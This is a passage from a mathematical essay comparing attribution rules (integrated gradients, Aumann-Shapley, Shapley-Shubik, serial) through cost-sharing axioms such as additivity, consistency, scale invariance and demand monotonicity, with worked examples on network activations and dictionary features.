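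Later work on continuous methods does not settle whether that would be enough. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) showed that if a method is linear, and small changes in the function's values cause only small changes in credit, then each credit is a weighted integral of the function. Integrated gradients does not meet the second condition. For example, the function sin(kx₁) cos(kx₂)/k shrinks to zero as k grows, but component 1's credit between (0, 0) and (1, 1) stays near 1/2.

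*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) also represents credits as integrals, but it allows a different set of weights for each component, whereas the conjecture requires all components to share the same paths. For monotone paths, Fanale finds essentially the same result as Lundstrom and colleagues. Fanale also confirms that non-monotone paths give complete attributions that no average of monotone paths can reproduce.

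### Is additivity a reasonable requirement?

All of these theorems depend on additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi defend it by arguing that attribution is a "forced linearization" of a function, and so should preserve any linear structure the function has. For example, a random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so they expect its credits to be the averages of the trees' credits. Additivity also lets a researcher work out the credits for each part of a sum separately.

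Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, accept that additivity is convenient but argue that it can produce bad rankings. They score a ranking by adding players one at a time, from the highest credit to the lowest, and summing the outputs at each step. In a four-player example, the Shapley value finds the best order for each of two games (4, 3, 2, 1 for one and 1, 2, 3, 4 for the other). Adding the two games also adds their Shapley values, and the sums give the order 1, 4, 3, 2. This order scores −30, the worst of the 24 possible orders, while the best scores 0.

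Li and colleagues found this example by random search, and its players interact erratically. The Shapley values still divide the total correctly, but they fail to predict the output for smaller groups of players, which is a different task. No set of four credits can describe all 16 groups, whether or not the rule is additive.

Still, additivity makes it easy to find different functions that get the same credits under a rule. For example, integrated gradients gives both components zero credit for x₁x₂ − x₁/2 − x₂/2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), so adding this function to a network leaves all its credits unchanged. But it lowers the output by 1/2 when only component 1 is on and leaves the output unchanged when both are on, so ablating component 2 has a different effect.

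A rule can satisfy the other usual axioms without being additive. Li and colleagues prove this for the egalitarian least core, which chooses the shares by solving an optimisation problem. Their own methods give up completeness as well as additivity. By contrast, Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and the dummy axiom, which they consider too restrictive.

Replacing additivity with a weaker axiom may not change the rule. *ESENSC* (2026) reviews a proof that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and differential marginality. Differential marginality compares the same two players in two games. If the difference between what they would add to any group of the other players is the same in both games, the difference between their shares must also be the same. This axiom follows from additivity together with symmetry, which requires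 interchangeable players to get equal shares. Anyone who keeps completeness and the dummy axiom but rejects the Shapley value must therefore also reject differential marginality.

For a language model, what additivity means depends on how the researcher measures the behaviour. A logit is the raw score that the model gives to a possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model converts the logits into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the logit of the correct one exceeds the other by 4x₁ + 4x₂. As both components go from 0 to 1, the logit difference rises from 0 to 8, and the correct answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9997. The credits for components 1 and 2 are:

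| Measure | Component 1 moves first | Component 2 moves first | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Probability | 0.482 and 0.018 | 0.018 and 0.482 | 0.250 and 0.250 |
| Reduction in loss | 0.675 and 0.018 | 0.018 and 0.675 | 0.346 and 0.346 |

For the logit difference, the path doesn't affect the credits because the components do not interact. Completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom are enough to determine them. Converting the logit difference to a probability makes the components interact. Whichever component moves first takes the probability most of the way to 1, so the choice of path almost entirely determines the credits.

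Additivity is reasonable when the sum means something. The probability that a model gives either of two answers is the sum of their probabilities, so it makes sense to add the credits for the two answers. The average of two probabilities is meaningful too. If a coin toss decides which of two models will answer, the chance of a given answer is the average of the two models' probabilities.

For a whole sentence, however, the probability is the product of the token probabilities, while the loss is the sum of the token losses. An auditor should therefore use the loss to add up credits over the tokens of a harmful reply, and the probability to add them up over different harmful replies. The two measures can rank the same components differently, and the axioms do not determine which one to use.

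## What singles out the straight path, and what does consistency mean?

Completeness, additivity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity narrow the choice to averages of monotone path methods. The Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial rules are all of this kind, so choosing between them requires a further criterion. Economists single out the Aumann-Shapley rule with an axiom called consistency, but the literature uses that word for three different properties, and the Shapley-Shubik rule has two of them.

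### Three properties with one name

Samet and Tauman explain aggregation consistency with a firm that makes red and blue cars. A red car costs as much to produce as a blue one, so the total cost depends only on the number of cars. The price of a car should therefore stay the same if the two colours are listed as separate goods. In general, if a function depends on several components only through their sum, each must get the same credit per unit as a single component equal to their sum would.

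The Aumann-Shapley rule has this property because such components have equal partial derivatives everywhere, and the rule averages those derivatives over the same line for each component. The Shapley-Shubik and serial rules lack this property. For (x₁ + x₂)³ with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the Aumann-Shapley rule gives both components 36 per unit. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives the first component 34 per unit and the second 46, while the serial rule gives the first 42.4 per unit and the second 4.

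An attribution rule satisfies reduced-problem consistency if removing a component and its credit from the calculation leaves the other components' credits unchanged. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), used a property of this kind to characterise the Shapley value. Suppose three components have the values 2, 3 and 1, and the output is the cube of their sum. To remove the component with value 3, we hold it at 3 and, for each setting of the other two, subtract from the output the credit it would get there. Applying the same rule to the resulting function must give the other two components the same credits as before.

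Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, the remaining function is s(s + 3)², where s is the sum of the other two components. It equals 108 at s = 3, or 36 per unit, so the credits are 72 and 36, as before. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the remaining function equals 53 when only the component with value 2 is on, 19 when only the component with value 1 is on, and 114 when both are. Averaging over the two orders gives 74 and 40, the same as the original credits. The serial rule also reproduces its original credits, 58 and 9.

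Friedman proved that all three rules are always consistent, and *Weak and strong consistency in additive cost sharing* extends the result to weighted versions of the rules and to other rules based on the order of arrival. So consistency doesn't single out the straight path. It can only extend a choice of rule from two components to any number, because the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules are each the only additive, consistent extension of their own two-component versions. If someone already prefers a split of 180 and 36 to one of 170 and 46 for two components, additivity and consistency determine the rest of the Aumann-Shapley rule, but that preference needs a separate justification.

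Whether a method is consistent also depends on how one defines the reduced problem, the one left for the others when someone leaves. *Consistent cost sharing* (Koster, 2011) considers people who want different amounts of a single good. Anyone who leaves takes particular units and pays the marginal cost of those units. For example, suppose three people want 1, 2 and 3 units, and the cost is the square of the total number of units, or 36. Average-cost pricing charges them 6, 12 and 18. The second person can leave with the third and fourth units, which cost exactly 12. The others then share the remaining 24 in proportion to their demands, so they still owe 6 and 18.

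The Shapley-Shubik rule fails under this definition. The serial rule passes for a suitable choice of units, but average-cost pricing is the only additive rule that passes for every eligible choice. *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices* also characterises Aumann-Shapley pricing by consistency in a reduced problem, as McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey (2004) define it. Since all three rules pass Friedman's test, any such characterisation must rely on a different reduced problem or on further conditions.

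The third meaning comes from SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 explanation method based on Shapley values. Its consistency axiom compares two functions, f and g. If switching on component i adds at least as much to f as to g, whichever other components are on, then i must get at least as much credit for f as for g. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, traces the uniqueness result behind SHAP to the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who called this property strong monotonicity.

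The Shapley-Shubik rule satisfies it because its credits are averages of exactly these additions. The Aumann-Shapley rule does not, because its credits also depend on what happens when components are partly on. With values 5 and 1, the functions (x₁ + x₂)³ and 25x₁ + x₂ + 18x₁x₂ both equal 125 when only the first component is on, 1 when only the second is on, and 216 when both are. The axiom therefore requires the same credits for both functions, but the Aumann-Shapley rule gives the first component 180 for the first function and 170 for the second. The serial rule also violates the axiom, giving that component 212 and 206.

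Van Batenburg showed with a counterexample that this axiom does not guarantee equal credit for interchangeable components, contrary to what Lundberg and Lee believed. A rule that always switches components on in one fixed order also satisfies the axiom, but it gives all the credit for x₁x₂ to whichever component is switched on last.

| Property | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
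| Aggregation consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Reduced-problem consistency, as Friedman defines it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP's consistency | No | Yes | No |

### How five axioms produce a straight line

The classical theorem uses aggregation consistency. For functions with continuous derivatives, the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only one that satisfies these five axioms:

- Completeness.
- Additivity.
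- Scale invariance.
- Aggregation consistency.
- Positivity, which is essentially the non-decreasing positivity of the repaired path theorem.

Billera and Heath proved a version of this in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, as did Mirman and Tauman in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*. Haimanko points out that aggregation consistency is the axiom that ties the pricing of many goods to the pricing of one.

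Samet and Tauman allow functions that decrease as well as increase. The classical theorem therefore applies almost unchanged to smooth networks, once we shift the baseline to zero and reverse the sign of any component that decreases.

The proof derives the credits without assuming that they come from a path. It starts with a single component, which gets the whole output by completeness. The next case is a power of a weighted sum, such as (2x₁ + 3x₂)⁴. In the new units y₁ = 2x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂, this is (y₁ + y₂)⁴, and by scale invariance the change of units leaves the credits unchanged. Aggregation consistency then gives y₁ and y₂ the same credit per unit, so the credits are proportional to 2x₁ and 3x₂.

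Additivity extends the result to every polynomial without a constant term, because each is a combination of powers of weighted sums. For example, x₁x₂ is half of (x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂². If x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the credits for (x₁ + x₂)² are 30 and 6, so component 1 gets (30 − 25)/2 = 2.5 and component 2 gets (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. Polynomials can approximate any function with continuous derivatives, and positivity ensures that functions with nearly equal derivatives get nearly equal credits. Since the Aumann-Shapley formula gives the right credits for powers of weighted sums, it must also give the right credits for every function with continuous derivatives.

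The dummy axiom is missing from the list because it follows from the others. Haimanko takes a component that the function doesn't depend on and replaces it with a mixture of two new ones with the same value, say one third of the first plus two thirds of the second. By scale invariance and aggregation consistency, the second must get twice as much credit as the first. But the function doesn't depend on either of them, so they are interchangeable and must also get equal credit, which is possible only if both get zero.

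Samet and Tauman also showed that, without completeness, the credit is the component's value times a weighted average of its partial derivative along the same straight line, with any nonnegative weights. So the other four axioms determine the line, and completeness only makes the weights uniform. Putting all the weight on the end of the line gives marginal-cost pricing.

In *Interpretability*, a 2024 post, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research recommends integrated gradients for use inside networks. One commenter discussing the post objected, rejecting completeness and seeing no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline. Someone with that view can put less weight on the part of the straight path near the baseline and keep the other four axioms.

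When demands are whole numbers, fewer axioms are enough to single out the rule. The discrete Aumann-Shapley rule treats each unit as a separate player and charges each customer the sum of the Shapley values of their units. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, proved that it is the only rule that satisfies additivity, the dummy axiom and No Merging or Splitting, which means that customers never gain by dividing their demand among several accounts or by pooling it with others.

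*Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation* (Bahel and Trudeau, 2013) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the property. The weak form requires only that a customer who splits pays the same total as before. In one of the paper's examples, a customer who pays 4 still pays 4 after splitting, but the split lowers a second customer's share from 2 to 1, so the second customer has a reason to pay the first to split. The strong form rules this out by requiring everyone else's share to stay the same. An auditor needs the strong form too, because otherwise splitting one component could move credit between two others.

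Bahel and Trudeau also found that infinitely many additive rules resist splitting, rather than just one, if customers who order nothing can still lower the cost by lending their technology. I don't think this is a problem for networks, because a component at its baseline is just a variable that has not moved, with no separate technology to lend.

### When a dictionary splits a feature

Splitting is routine in interpretability. Researchers usually extract learned features by training a dictionary, a list of directions whose weighted sum approximately reproduces a layer's activations. A larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several more specific ones, so a dog feature might be replaced by features for different breeds. The researcher who picks the dictionary's size therefore also decides how finely to divide the dog feature, and it would be awkward if that choice changed the total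 credit that dog features receive.

Take (x₁ + x₂)³ with values 5 and 1 again, and suppose a larger dictionary splits the first component into features with values 2 and 3 that matter only through their sum. The Aumann-Shapley rule still gives 36 per unit, so the two features get 72 and 108, for a total of 180.

Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the second component used to arrive either first, adding 1, or last, adding 91, for an average of 46. Now it can also arrive between the two features, adding 19 or 37. This lowers its average over the six orders to 40, so the pair's total rises from 170 to 176.

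Under the serial rule, all three features first rise to 1, which takes the output to 27 and gives each of them 9. The two larger features then rise to 2, which takes the output to 125 and gives each of them another 49. The last 91 goes to the largest feature alone. The two larger features together receive 207, down from 212.

| How the dictionary represents the first component | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
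|---|---|---|---|
| One feature of 5 | 180 | 170 | 212 |
| Features of 2 and 3 | 180 | 176 | 207 |
| Five features of 1 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Limit of ever more, ever smaller features | 180 | 182.5 | 125 |

The serial rule does worst here. When the features are tiny, they all reach their final values almost immediately and raise the output to 125, and the second component then gets nearly all of the remaining 91. The network computes the same thing in every row. The Aumann-Shapley rule is stable, but it violates demand monotonicity, one of the axioms that *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1999) uses to characterise competing rules.

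When a feature is split, its parts can fall in a ranking even though their total credit stays the same. An auditor who inspects only features with a credit above 150 would look at the original feature but miss both of its successors, which have credits of 72 and 108. The stable total helps only if the auditor knows which features to group together.

In practice, the parts of a split feature seldom point in exactly the same direction, so they matter through more than their sum and aggregation consistency does not strictly apply. Fortunately the straight path has a more general property. Let a be the list of a layer's activations and a′ the baseline, and average the gradient ∇f along the line between them:

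g = ∫₀¹ ∇f( a′ + t(a − a′) ) dt

A dictionary divides the change a − a′ into a sum v₁ + … + vₖ, with one term for each feature. To apply the Aumann-Shapley rule to the features, we let all the terms grow together from nothing to full size, so that at time t the activations are a′ + t(v₁ + … + vₖ). This is the same straight line for every dictionary. By the chain rule, feature j changes the output at the rate vⱼ · ∇f, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Averaging over t gives the credit:

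φⱼ = vⱼ · g

The vector g does not depend on the dictionary. The credit of any group of features is the dot product of g with the group's sum, however finely the dictionary divides that sum. The credits of all the features add up to (a − a′) · g, which is the total change in output.

In the example, g is (36, 36). A dictionary could split (5, 0) into (2, 1) and (3, −1), which point in different directions. Their credits are 108 and 72, which still add up to 180, and the second component's credit stays at 36. If a larger dictionary's features do not add up to the feature they replace, the total changes by the dot product of g with the discrepancy. The Shapley-Shubik and serial rules have no such fixed vector, because the paths they use depend on the list of features.

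Real dictionaries leave an error, the part of the activations that their features don't reproduce. If a researcher treats the error as one more component that grows from zero, every dictionary has the same line and the same g. If the researcher instead holds the error at its actual value while the features grow, the line starts at a different point for each dictionary, so credits may differ between dictionaries.

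### Rotating the axes

Apollo Research argued that good behaviour under a change of coordinates singles out integrated gradients inside networks. Apollo added a fifth axiom to the four that Sundararajan and colleagues listed in 2017. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one set of axes for describing it. We can therefore rotate the axes until the first one points along the activation vector. With a baseline of zero, all the other coordinates are then zero. The fifth axiom requires that the first coordinate get all the credit, since the others are inactive.

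The premise is more convincing for layers whose activations go straight into another matrix multiplication than for layers where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. In the second kind, the neurons' own axes are special, and a rotation mixes values that the network processes separately.

The proof sketch in the post cites Friedman for the claim that the original four axioms allow only averages of monotone path methods, then uses a test function to eliminate every path except the straight one. Apart from a constant, the test function is u × exp(−|w|²), where u is the coordinate along the activation vector and w is the list of perpendicular coordinates. The function falls off as the activations move away from the line. The post claims that any monotone path other than the straight one gives positive credit to some perpendicular coordinate.

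The appeal to Friedman is the same mistake as in the 2017 paper, and adding non-decreasing positivity repairs it here too.

The test function mostly works as Apollo Research intended. If two components go from 0 to 1, with component 1 moving first, u rises from 0 to √2, while w goes from 0 to −1/√2 and back to 0. The credit for w is the integral of 1 − exp(−w²) over u, or about 0.20 of a total output of 1.41. The reverse order and the average of the two orders give the same credit. With three or more components, a single perpendicular coordinate can get negative credit, which contradicts a remark in the sketch. But the total credit for all the perpendicular coordinates is still an integral of this form, and it is positive for every monotone path that leaves the straight line.

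These paths are monotone only in the original axes. In the rotated axes, w leaves its starting value and then returns to it, which cannot happen on a monotone path. If a researcher rotates the axes first and then applies the Shapley-Shubik rule, w starts and ends at the same value, so it never moves and gets no credit. The same is true of the serial rule and every other average of monotone path methods, so the fifth axiom, as worded, excludes none of them.

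The proof needs the stronger assumption that the rule follows the same paths through activation space whichever axes the researcher uses. This makes the test function unnecessary, because the paths must then also be monotone in the rotated axes. In those axes all coordinates but one must stay at zero, and only the straight line does that.

We can also reach the conclusion without using paths. Suppose each part v of the change in activations gets credit v · G, where the vector G depends on the function but not on how the change is divided. Credits then add up over every division. Suppose also that the rule is complete and linear, and that it satisfies the dummy axiom for directions as well as components, so v gets no credit if moving the activations along v never affects the output.

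If a function depends only on one weighted sum of the activations, c · x, it does not change in any direction perpendicular to c, so G must be a multiple of c. When the weighted sum differs between the baseline and the actual values, completeness determines the multiple, and G equals the average gradient g. Every polynomial is a sum of functions of this kind, so by linearity G equals g for all polynomials. Requiring functions with similar gradients to have similar credits extends this to all functions with continuous derivatives. Under these conditions, integrated gradients is the only rule whose credits remain consistent across every change of dictionary. I find this a better reason to use it inside networks than the fifth axiom.

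It does not help us choose the dictionary, though. In the example, we could write (5, 1) as (3, 3) plus (2, −2), and the credits would be 216 and 0. We could also treat (5, 1) as a single feature and give it all the credit. In the discussion of the post, a defender of the method acknowledged that for a single input, the direction that mattered is trivially that of the activation vector. Making every activation vector its own feature would be useless, so the researchers look for a small set of directions that the network reuses across many inputs. They also leave the choice of baseline open, partly because the average activations of one layer often do not produce the average activations of the next.

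To combine inputs, Apollo Research takes the root mean square of the credits, which prevents positive and negative credits from cancelling. This sacrifices completeness, as Apollo Research acknowledges, but also stability under splitting. Suppose a feature has a credit of 1 on each of 100 inputs, so its root mean square is 1. If a larger dictionary splits it into two features that are each active on 50 of those inputs, each has a root mean square of 0.71, and the total rises to 1.41. A plain average would give them 0.5 each and keep the total at 1, but it would give zero to a feature that raises the output on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half.

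## Which axioms cannot be held together?

Integrated gradients keeps the total credit stable when a dictionary splits a feature, but it can lower a feature's credit when the feature fires more strongly. Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 that no rule satisfying additivity and the dummy axiom can both keep the total stable under splitting and never lower a feature's credit when it fires more strongly. Their theorem also lists the combinations of axioms that are possible.

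### Four axioms and three rules

Friedman and Moulin assume additivity and the dummy axiom, then consider four more:

- Scale invariance: changing a component's units leaves all credits unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if the function never decreases in a component, raising that component never lowers its credit.
- The average-cost axiom: if only the sum of the components matters, credits are proportional to their values. This is a special case of aggregation consistency.
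- The upper bound: if only the sum matters, no component gets more credit than the output would be if all the components had its value.

For (x₁ + x₂)³ with values 5 and 1, the upper bound limits the second component to (1 + 1)³ = 8.

Of the six possible pairs of the axioms scale invariance, demand monotonicity, the upper bound and average cost, only three can be satisfied together, so no rule satisfies three of the four axioms. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity together allow only random-order rules, which switch the components fully on one at a time and average over the orders with fixed weights. Among these, only the Shapley-Shubik rule treats all components alike. Only the serial rule satisfies both demand monotonicity and the upper bound, and only the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies both scale invariance and the average-cost axiom.

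| | Shapley-Shubik | Serial | Aumann-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demand monotonicity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Average-cost axiom | No | No | Yes |
| Upper bound | No | Yes | No |
| Credits for (x₁ + x₂)³ at 5 and 1 | 170 and 46 | 212 and 4 | 180 and 36 |

The last row shows four of the failures. The average-cost axiom requires shares of 180 and 36, which only the Aumann-Shapley rule gives. Only the serial rule keeps the second component's share below 8.

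The theorem is easier to understand in terms of paths. Under scale invariance, a path stretches with the actual values, so doubling x₂ doubles the x₂-coordinate of every point on it. Under demand monotonicity, raising x₂ may extend component 2's movement but must not shift the earlier part. If that part shifted, we could choose a function that is steep only where component 2 used to move, and component 2's credit would fall. A path can meet both conditions only if each component goes all the way to its actual value while the others stay fixed, as in a random-order rule.

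Suppose the output stays at zero until x₁ + x₂ passes 2. If the components have values 5 and 1, component 2 gets no credit under the upper bound, so it must reach its full value by the time the sum reaches 2. The same reasoning for every pair of values, together with demand monotonicity, forces the two components to rise at equal speed until one reaches its full value.

Simple examples also show why two of the other pairs fail. The average-cost axiom gives the second component 36, but the upper bound allows at most 8. Scale invariance conflicts with the upper bound when both components go from 0 to 1. If we measure component 1 in units one fifth the size, the bound requires component 2 to reach 1 by the time 5x₁ + x₂ reaches 2. If we rescale component 2 instead, component 1 must reach 1 by the time x₁ + 5x₂ reaches 2. Under scale invariance, both limits must hold, but when the last component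 reaches 1, both sums equal 6, so that component violates its limit.

The remaining impossible pair is demand monotonicity and the average-cost axiom, and it is the one that affects integrated gradients.

### Changing the units

The serial rule began as a way to share the cost of a single good. Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, proposed that the person with the lowest demand, q₁, pay 1/n of the cost of producing nq₁ units. The next person pays the same amount plus an equal share of the next increase in cost, and so on. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, the second component gets half of 2³, which is 4. The first gets the other half plus the remaining 208, or 212 in total.

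Now measure the second component in units one fifth the size. Its value becomes 5, and the function becomes (x₁ + x₂/5)³, so the output is still 216. The components now rise together all the way, which is the straight path, and the credits become 180 and 36. Other units give other answers:

| Value of component 2 in the new units | Credit for component 1 | Credit for component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 214.8 | 1.2 |
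| 1 | 212 | 4 |
| 5 | 180 | 36 |
| 10 | 151.3 | 64.8 |
| 100 | 127.5 | 88.5 |

By choosing the units, a researcher could give the second component any credit between 1 and 91. This dependence on units may be tolerable when all the demands are in litres of the same water, but the units of a network's activations are arbitrary. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Doubling the input to such a neuron and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but never changes the network's output. The serial rule may then give different credits for two networks that behave identically, which seems a good reason not to use it on raw activations.

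The serial rule can be repaired if we give up additivity. *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing* (Koster, 1998) studies the Moulin-Shenker rule, which raises all components at speeds that make their credits grow equally fast. Each component stops when it reaches its actual value. The rule satisfies scale invariance and demand monotonicity, and for (x₁ + x₂)³ it gives credits of 212 and 4 in any units.

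The path now depends on the function, so adding a term that involves only one component can change another component's credit. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the Moulin-Shenker rule gives each component 1.5. If we add 2x₂, the rule raises component 2 a third as fast as component 1. Component 1's credit falls to 1.17, and component 2 gets the remaining 3.83 of the new total of 5. Because each component's speed is one divided by its partial derivative, the rule also requires every partial derivative to stay above some positive number, a condition that cost functions can meet but networks rarely do.

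Koster also discusses ordinality, a stronger requirement due to Sprumont that credits stay the same under any increasing change of scale, including nonlinear ones. The Shapley-Shubik and Moulin-Shenker rules satisfy it, but the Aumann-Shapley rule does not. Suppose we record the second component in (x₁ + x₂)³ by its square, which still runs from 0 to 1. A straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, so the Aumann-Shapley credits change from 180 and 36 to 192.5 and 23.5. The Shapley-Shubik credits stay at 170 and 46 because that rule uses only the outputs with each component fully on or fully off.

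This matters when a researcher must choose whether to credit a neuron's value before or after its activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of the neuron's calculation. If that function is strictly increasing, the two values carry the same information, yet integrated gradients may assign them different credits. The Shapley-Shubik rule avoids this problem, but its credits change when a researcher rotates the axes or splits a feature, while those from integrated gradients do not. No rule with additivity and the dummy axiom can satisfy both ordinality and the average-cost axiom. Ordinality includes scale invariance, so by Friedman and Moulin's theorem only the Aumann-Shapley rule could satisfy all four, and it is not ordinal.

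### When a feature fires more strongly

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, illustrates the failure of demand monotonicity with the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which comes from the cost sharing literature. With a baseline of zero, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². It has the same value everywhere on the straight line, so the Aumann-Shapley credit for component 1 is x₁x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². The table shows component 1's credit when x₂ is 1:

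| x₁ | Output | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The output rises with x₁, but once x₁ exceeds x₂, component 1's Aumann-Shapley credit falls as x₁ grows. A larger x₁ tilts the rule's straight-line path into a region where x₁ is large relative to x₂, so an extra unit of x₁ adds little. Chen points out that under the Shapley-Shubik rule, the new path covers the old one, so raising x₁ cannot reduce component 1's credit.

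The function's lack of smoothness at the baseline isn't the cause. Adding 0.1 to the denominator makes the function smooth there, and the Aumann-Shapley credits are still 0.238, 0.209 and 0.115.

This makes a feature's credit a poor guide to how strongly the feature fired. Suppose a deception feature's activation, x₁, is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, while everything else in the layer stays the same. The output is higher on the second prompt, but the deception feature's credit is 64% lower. The other component's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.81, although its activation has not changed. An auditor who sorts prompts by the deception feature's credit would put these two in the wrong order.

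Raising a component's value can lower its Aumann-Shapley credit only when returns diminish, meaning that the partial derivative with respect to that component falls as the component rises. Sun and Sundararajan note that every scale-invariant path method is monotone when marginal costs increase. The cubic function meets that condition, so it doesn't show the problem. But diminishing returns are common in networks. The example equals x₂ times component 1's share of the total activation, and language models contain similar operations because their normalisation layers divide activations by a measure of their overall size.

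Chen argues that demand monotonicity may not always be necessary. One of the paper's examples is min(0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, 0.3), for which the credits at (1, 1) are 0.2 and 0.1. At (2, 2) the output is capped at 0.3, and Chen suggests credits of 0.15 each, which would lower the first feature's credit. But demand monotonicity applies only when one feature changes alone, and here x₂ also rises from 1 to 2, so the example doesn't show a conflict.

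Chen's other suggestion, to measure the effect of an increase by using the earlier input as the baseline, is more useful. Only the deception feature changes between (1, 1) and (9, 1), so every monotone path method attributes the full 0.4 rise in the output to it. This works if the auditor has two prompts that differ only in that feature's activation, but other activations usually differ too.

Demand monotonicity compares different values of a component under the same function. The Aumann-Shapley rule does best when we compare partial derivatives instead. Young's *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation* (1985) considers managers who might change a firm's production methods to reduce the costs charged to their own products. To reward real efficiency, a cost-sharing method should lower the unit cost it charges to a product when that product's marginal cost falls everywhere. Young proved that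 the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only symmetric method that does this.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved a counterpart for smooth networks, showing that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity compares credit per unit across components as well as across functions. They extended the result to networks with kinks by adding non-decreasing positivity or adjusting the monotonicity axiom.

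The comparison across components rules out the Shapley-Shubik rule. In one of Chen's examples, a lender counts payments that are more than two months late (x₁) and payments that are one to two months late (x₂). Each payment of the first kind should matter more than each of the second. Suppose the risk score is (1.1x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. The Shapley-Shubik rule assigns 44 to each of the five payments that are more than two months late and 54.6 to the other one. Integrated gradients assigns 46.5 and 42.3, which is the right order.

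### When several components rise together

*On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Sprumont, 2004) extends demand monotonicity to groups. Under group monotonicity, if several people increase their demands, they can't all pay less as a result. The serial rule satisfies this, but the Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik rules don't.

A small example is the output x₃ × min(1, x₁ + x₂), where components 1 and 2 detect the same thing and component 3 switches their effect on. If component 3 stays at 1 and the two detectors each rise from 0.5 to 1, the output stays at 1, because either detector is now enough by itself.

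| Credit for each detector | Aumann-Shapley | Shapley-Shubik | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Both at 1 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.125 |

So under the Shapley-Shubik rule, a component's credit does not fall when that component alone rises, but two redundant components can both lose credit when they rise together. A network can easily compute the function in this counterexample, so an auditor could see the credit of both detectors fall on an input where both fire more strongly. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost‐Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) characterises the serial rule with group monotonicity as the key axiom. That result is less useful for networks because the serial rule depends on units.

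*Why Groups Matter* (2024) proposes a related axiom for models used in finance: raising one feature should raise the credit of the group it belongs to. If all features are in one group, completeness guarantees this. For smaller groups, integrated gradients can violate the axiom, as it does for single components. This happens, for example, when a group consists of x₁ from x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂) and a feature with no effect.

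Moulin and Sprumont's other axiom, solidarity, requires that when only one person's demand increases, the other people's payments do not move in opposite directions. A method is separable if it charges each person their own cost when those costs do not interact. Additivity and the dummy axiom together guarantee separability, but Moulin and Sprumont proved that no separable method satisfies solidarity.

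The function x₁x₂ + (x₁ + x₃ − x₁x₃) shows the difficulty. Component 1 makes component 2 more useful and component 3 less useful. When x₁ is 0 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, component 2 has no effect and component 3 gets credit for the whole output of 1. Raising only x₁ to 1 raises the output to 2. The Aumann-Shapley, Shapley-Shubik and serial rules then all raise component 2's credit from 0 to 0.5 and cut component 3's from 1 to 0.5.

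Moulin and Sprumont found that the Shapley-Shubik and serial rules satisfy solidarity if components always reinforce one another or always substitute for one another. Networks contain both kinds of interaction, so this result doesn't cover them. Solidarity also isn't obviously desirable in an explanation, because in the example component 1 helps one component and replaces the other.

### Credit for what a group can do alone

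Another requirement from economics is core stability, which means that no group of customers is charged more than it would pay to buy the service by itself. A group that was charged more would have a reason to leave. For a network's output, the corresponding requirement is that every group of components gets at least as much credit as the output it produces while all the others are at their baselines.

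Often no credits meet this condition. If either of two components is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, each should get at least 1, but there is only 1 to share. Even when the condition can be met, it conflicts with monotonicity. Young, in separate work in 1985, gave an example with five players. In terms of components, each of which is on or off, the outputs are:

| Components switched on | Output before | Output after |
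|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

Any other group produces the largest output of any listed group it contains, or zero if it contains none. Each component belongs to exactly three of the first five groups, so adding up these groups' credits counts every component three times. Before the change, the five groups' minimum credits add up to 33, exactly three times the total of 11, so no group can get more than its minimum. The only possible credits for components 1 to 5 are 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1.

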